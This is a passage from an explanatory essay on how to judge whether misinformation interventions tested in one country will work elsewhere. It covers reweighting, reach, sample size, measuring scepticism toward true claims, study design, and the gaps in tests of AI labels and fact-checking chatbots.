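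The formula assumes that people in the same group respond the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail by replacing age with language skill, which in their example does not influence the treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would distort it. Researchers who recorded only language skill could not tell whether New Yorkers were older or had learned languages younger.

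Digital literacy may be a stand-in for other traits, such as age or schooling. In one country the people who struggle with phones may be mostly elderly, while in another many may be teenagers who have never owned one. If age or schooling determines how much a lesson helps, people with low digital literacy will respond differently in the two countries. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* notes that traits like literacy aren't randomised, so a difference between groups may be caused by something else that goes with the trait. It suggests randomising the suspected cause. Researchers can't randomly make people literate, but they can randomly give some participants a text and others a recording of it. If the recording closes the gap between groups, reading was the obstacle.

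Reweighting a study's data to match a new population has also performed poorly. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, they used one site's data to predict a range that should contain the other's result 95% of the time. The ranges missed too often, even after adjustment for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Adjusting sometimes did worse than ignoring the differences, because it made the predictions look more certain than they were. The organisers were trying to run identical studies, so results should be harder to predict across trials that differ in recruitment and wording.

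Jin and colleagues offer a partial solution. They measure how far apart two populations are on observable traits, in standard deviations (SD), and find that the unexplained difference in results, also in standardised units, is usually no larger than that distance. Researchers applying a result to a new place could therefore widen its margin of error in line with the observable gap. The online Indians and the villagers differ by 70 percentage points on college degrees and 79 on WhatsApp use. By my calculation they are about 2.2 SD apart, so the widened margin would include almost any effect in the villages.

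That calculation is only an illustration, since Jin and colleagues warn against using the rule when recruitment changes, such as from students to middle-aged people. Still, it suggests that some differences are too large to adjust for statistically, and that researchers have to run the trial in the villages.

### Adding reach

The next step is to multiply the estimated effect by the share of people who would receive and understand the safeguard, without counting the same loss twice. If a trial averages over everyone who was shown a lesson, its estimate already accounts for those who didn't understand it, so the planner should multiply only by the share who would receive it. If the estimate covers only people who understood the lesson, the planner should multiply by both the share who would receive it and the share of recipients who would understand it.

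Facebook's tips, for example, raised discernment in the online Indian sample by an average of about 0.06 points, counting people who didn't understand them. If the tips reached only 40% of people outside the survey, the average gain there would be about 0.025 points.

Researchers need to measure understanding separately in each place, because it depends on the lesson as well as the person. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when a treatment affects an outcome through a trait such as understanding, researchers must weight the results by how common that trait would be in the target population after treatment. In a small pilot, a researcher can read the tips to 300 people in the district, ask them what the tips meant, and estimate the share who understood to within about six percentage points, for a small fraction of the cost of a trial.

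Multiplying reach by effect within each group is also better than multiplying the averages, because the people a safeguard reaches are often those it helps most. Suppose the invented lesson reaches half of the high-literacy people in the district and a fifth of the others.

| Invented example | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online panel, everyone sees the lesson | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.082 SD |
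| District, everyone sees the lesson | 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 | 0.037 SD |
| District, with realistic reach | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.016 SD |

The district gets a fifth of the effect found in the published trial. This might still be worth having if the lesson is a voice note that costs almost nothing to send, but not if it needs teachers.

Survey experiments rarely measure how many people a safeguard would reach. In the trial by Jaidka and colleagues, at least 98% of the people assigned to the chatbot in each country exchanged a message with it, because it was part of a survey they had agreed to take. Africa Check's subscribers opened about 11% of the links it sent them.

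### How many people a comparison needs

Small effects require large trials. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total.

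Showing that the effect differs between two countries is much harder, because each country's estimate has its own error. If the effect is 0.10 SD larger in Brazil than in India, detecting the difference takes about 3,140 people per group in each country, or 12,560 in total. Halving the difference to 0.05 SD quadruples the total to about 50,000, sixteen times as many as in the single trial. This calculation gives the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) its title. An interaction is a difference between effects.

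Hardly any misinformation trial is this large. The 16-country experiment on prompts and tips had roughly 500 people per group in each country, enough to detect an effect of about 0.18 SD in one country or a difference of about 0.25 SD between two. It could still test whether the size of the effect varied with national characteristics, because that analysis used data from all 16 countries, but it could not reliably show whether the effect was larger in Egypt or Mexico. Jaidka and colleagues calculate that their tests of the chatbot's immediate effect on discernment had only 25% to 29% power within each country.

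The common claim that a safeguard "worked in the United States but not in India" is very weak evidence that its effect differs between the two countries. If the effect is the same in both and each trial has 80% power, there is a 32% chance that exactly one trial will produce a statistically significant result. At 27% power, the chance is about 39%. Researchers should report the difference between the two effects with its margin of error, so that readers can see how large a difference is consistent with the data.

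Low reach makes a safeguard's effect even harder to detect. A trial with 1,570 people per group would miss the district's effect of 0.037 SD about four times in five. Detecting an effect of 0.016 SD would take nearly 60,000 people per group, which only a platform or a phone company could supply. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using separate studies to measure reach and the effect on people reached, then multiplying the two.

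A trial needs fewer participants if it asks them to rate similar claims before the treatment. If those answers explain half of the variation in later ones, the trial needs only half as many people. Assigning whole villages or chat groups increases the number needed, because neighbours resemble each other. With 23 people per village and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, a trial needs about twice as many participants as one that assigns individuals.

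### What to measure

In the database that Blair and colleagues compiled, 54 of the 73 estimates for debunking measured only belief in false items. A safeguard that persuaded people to disbelieve all items, including true ones, would score well on that measure.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the meta-analysis covering 40 countries, reports that people are somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 SD, so they may not need much encouragement to doubt.

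In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested how such interventions affect belief in true claims. In autumn 2022 they ran the same online experiment with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated two false and three true claims on a four-point scale. Besides a control group, there were six treatments, which were existing kinds of fact-check, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, plus a redesigned version of each that the researchers hoped would cause less general doubt. The new fact-check, for example, focused on the claim rather than the politician who made it.

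| Change on a four-point scale | United States | Poland | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims, fact-check naming the politician | −0.35 | −0.21 | not significant |
| Belief in false claims, fact-check on the claim alone | −0.37 | −0.29 | not significant |
| Treatments that made people more sceptical of true claims | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | none significant |
| Size of that extra scepticism | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.16 | |

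The redesigned versions did no better than the originals, though more than a third of American participants failed a question checking whether they had absorbed the message. Only the two fact-checks in the United States improved discernment. In Poland, news coverage that stressed misinformation without explaining its rarity reduced discernment. A week later, all the effects in the United States, good and bad, had disappeared. Hoes and colleagues did not run a follow-up elsewhere.

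The tips on spotting biased news did not reduce belief in false information in the United States, and in Poland only the fact-checks did. The abstract's claim that all the interventions reduced this belief is therefore overstated.

Hong Kong is the only place in the study outside the West, and it is rich, so it is a poor guide to cities like Lagos or Lahore. With about 280 people per group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a fact-check effect as large as the American one, so fact-checks probably did less in Hong Kong. Hoes and colleagues suggest that their sample there was too young, with 9% aged 55 or over compared with about a third in the other two countries, or that political opinions were already settled. The experiment could easily have missed a rise in scepticism as large as the American one, so it is unclear whether scepticism also rose in Hong Kong.

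Extra scepticism about true claims matters more where false claims are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 claims someone sees are false. On the American figures, the fact-check naming the politician would take 0.35 points off belief in each of those 5 and 0.11 points off belief in each of the other 95, so the loss would be nearly six times the gain. It would make people's ratings more accurate overall only if more than about 23% of the claims were false. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but doubting a true report about a football transfer is harmless, while believing in a false cure can kill. Still, a planner can't weigh the gain against the loss if a trial measures belief only in false claims.

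Better measurement can change the conclusion about whether a safeguard works. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helps people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. The study used receiver operating characteristic analysis, which in effect measures how often a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. Someone who lowers every rating by the same amount gets the same score.

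A sensible minimum is to measure whether people believe and share true and false local claims, and to measure again after a few weeks. Asking people whether a safeguard helped them can't replace these measurements. Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who received political information from a chatbot thought they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at recognising misinformation.

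### Choosing a design

Researchers have mostly tested transfer in one of three ways.

| Design | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same trial in many countries | Whether one fixed measure has a similar effect on similar people | Its effect on people the recruiter can't reach; whether a local version would do better |
| A local redesign | Whether that version works for that population | Why it did better or worse than the original |
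| A field test on a platform | How many people notice it, and what they then do | What they believe; its effect on people who don't use the platform |

Comparing countries directly requires running the same trial in each one. *Sign Congruence, External Validity and Replication* (2024) formally proves a version of this. Unless two studies have essentially the same design, comparing the size or even the direction of their results can mislead people about whether an effect generalises. A game in Jordan and a game in India differ in their players, lessons and tests, so we can't infer from their results how Jordanians and Indians differ.

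Researchers can use the same design in every country while adapting the wording. Hoes and colleagues wrote their materials as sentences with gaps, such as "Recently, [actor] claimed that [statement]", and filled them with politicians of comparable standing in each country. This keeps the structure of the treatment constant without showing Polish participants a fact-check about an American senator. The method works less well for games and videos, whose jokes and characters are harder to replace.

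A trial of a locally redesigned safeguard would be far more informative if it also included the original. If the researchers in northern India had given some players the unadapted Bad News game, they could have learned whether their adaptation weakened it. The Delhi team made a similar comparison between two presenters. The extra group costs money, and the difference between two versions of a safeguard will usually be smaller than the effect of either, as the sample-size figures show.

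Platforms are best placed to measure reach and behaviour. WhatsApp could test a reminder or a forwarding limit in randomly chosen regions. But a count of forwards doesn't separate true messages from false ones, so a reminder that discouraged all sharing would look like a success. The company also decides whether to run the test and publish the results.

For a health ministry with a modest budget, I would start with the comprehension pilot, since it is cheap and can show early on if the lesson is a bad idea. If most people understand the lesson, the ministry could run a trial using both true and false claims, with about 3,140 people recruited at home or through clinics. It could then send the lesson to the contact lists of randomly chosen clinics and measure how many people open it. A trial in a second country is worth paying for mainly when someone there intends to use the result.

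### What tests of AI safeguards leave out

Tests of AI labels, detectors and chatbots fall short of this standard in several ways. Label experiments generally show participants the label directly, so to estimate the effect on a real platform, researchers need to multiply the results by the share of AI-made posts that platforms label and the share of viewers who notice the label. The few label trials from the Global South also leave out people with little schooling, so reweighting can't extend the results to that group.

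Tests that use only AI-made content also leave out genuine images with false captions. These are the largest category of visual misinformation in 2026, according to figures that Jaidka and colleagues cite from 49 fact-checking organisations.

Most of the evidence on chatbots in African and South Asian languages concerns whether their answers are accurate, and very little concerns what users do with those answers. An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a correct answer lowers belief in a rumour by 0.4 SD and a wrong one, which confirms the rumour, raises it by the same amount. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time lowers belief by 0.36 SD on average. One that is right 70% of the time lowers it by 0.16 SD, less than half as much, and one that is right 50% of the time has no average effect. If only one person in twenty asks the chatbot about the rumour, the average reductions across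 the whole population are 0.018 SD at 95% accuracy and 0.008 SD at 70%.

Developers often quote a benchmark score for a different system from the one people use. Jaidka and colleagues based their chatbot on Sniffer, a detection model that classified 88% of image and caption pairs correctly on a standard test. The chatbot itself ran on a general-purpose Llama model following a script modeled on Sniffer's steps, so the 88% does not measure how often its verdicts would be right on new images.

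AI systems also change faster than trials can finish. By the time Jaidka and colleagues reported their results in 2026, more than a year after the trial began, people were using far more capable chatbots. A fact-checking organisation could track the accuracy of each new model at little cost by testing it in Hausa, Bengali or Quechua on a private set of true and false local rumours, including some with spelling mistakes and some recorded as voice notes. The effect of a correct or incorrect answer on readers probably changes more slowly, so a trial with people every few years might be enough to keep the estimate of that effect usable.
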